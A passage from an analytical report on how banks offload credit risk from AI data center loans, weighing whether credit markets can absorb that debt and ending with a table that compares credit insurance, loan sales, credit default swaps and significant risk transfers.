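There is little evidence of completed data center SRTs. Seligson and Scigliuzzo (2025) reported in December that Morgan Stanley had held preliminary talks with investors about a transfer tied to loans to AI infrastructure businesses. Ten months later, 李 wrote that Morgan Stanley had used an SRT to transfer some of its data center exposure, citing earlier Bloomberg reporting. The article doesn't give the SRT's size or price or name the investors. It may describe a completed deal, or it may misreport the preliminary talks as one.

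Some deals have probably closed. 董 writes that lenders had used risk transfers to manage their exposure to Oracle-linked data centers. Crescent Capital Group, which invests in SRTs, said the SRTs that hedge AI-related risks were growing especially strongly in 2026. But without the terms of any deal, nobody outside the market can tell how much protection the banks got or what it cost.

### Whether credit markets can absorb the risk

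Citadel's Pablo Salame thought the credit market was getting jammed because it lacked a good way to offload AI risk. The stalled sale of the Project Jupiter loan and HSBC's 15% discount both support his view. Blue Owl had failed to find outside investors for a $4 billion CoreWeave data center project, according to 李. In *AI bond deluge tests credit market’s appetite*, Baird-Remba (2026) cited credit strategists who said that years of poorly signaled AI borrowing were also straining bond investors' portfolios.

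The SRT market is the best evidence against Salame's view. Crescent expected banks to sell about $45 billion of SRTs in 2026, a record, and investors were still buying, though they had begun to ask for better terms. Crescent invests in SRTs and has an interest in promoting them, but banks would struggle to sell a record amount in a completely jammed market.

AI loans were still a small part of the SRT market in September, according to now財經's *AI融資丨滙控傳通過SRT交易對沖數據中心貸款風險*, but the market might have trouble absorbing many more. Investors would have to provide $4 billion to cover the first 8% of the $50 billion in Oracle-linked construction debt. That is almost a tenth of the year's expected SRT sales, and the loans all depend on one tenant.

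According to *Data centre securitisation* (Stan, 2026), the staff of the US Securities and Exchange Commission agreed in August 2026 that data center securitizations fall outside a rule that makes sponsors keep part of the risk. This could make it easier for developers to sell bonds backed by rent and use the money to repay their banks. But the staff's letter has no legal force, and it doesn't create demand for the bonds.

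Salame seems right about large construction loans that depend on Oracle or a neocloud. Banks could find buyers for some of this debt, but only at prices that removed much of the benefit of selling. His remark is less convincing about AI debt as a whole, since the strongest cloud companies could still sell huge amounts of bonds.

Even a successful transfer may leave some of the risk with banks. The Bank of England has warned that they can remain exposed through their loans to private credit funds. If a fund borrows from one bank to take on another bank's data center risk, a large enough loss could pass through the fund to the lending bank.

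### The four methods compared

| | Credit insurance | Loan sale | CDS | SRT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who takes the risk | Insurers | Other banks or investment funds | Banks, hedge funds and other investors | Mostly pension, sovereign wealth and hedge funds, sometimes insurers |
| Money in advance | Usually none | The full price | Collateral that changes with the contract's value | Usually the full amount of the cover |
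| Losses covered | An agreed share of each loss | All later losses on the part sold | The fall in the named company's bonds if it defaults | The first losses on a pool, up to a limit |
| Effect on capital | The insurers' risk weight replaces the borrower's on the insured part | Frees all the capital for the part sold, minus any loss on the sale | Similar to insurance if the contract matches the loan | Can free more than insurance, but the bank's remaining slice still needs capital |
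| Client relationship | Bank stays the lender but needs insurers' consent to major changes | Client may have to agree, and the bank loses its vote | Client need not know | Bank stays the lender, and the client may not know |
| Where it fails | Insurers reach their limits or dispute a claim | Buyers offer too little | The project defaults but the named company doesn't | Several large loans default together and exhaust the cover |
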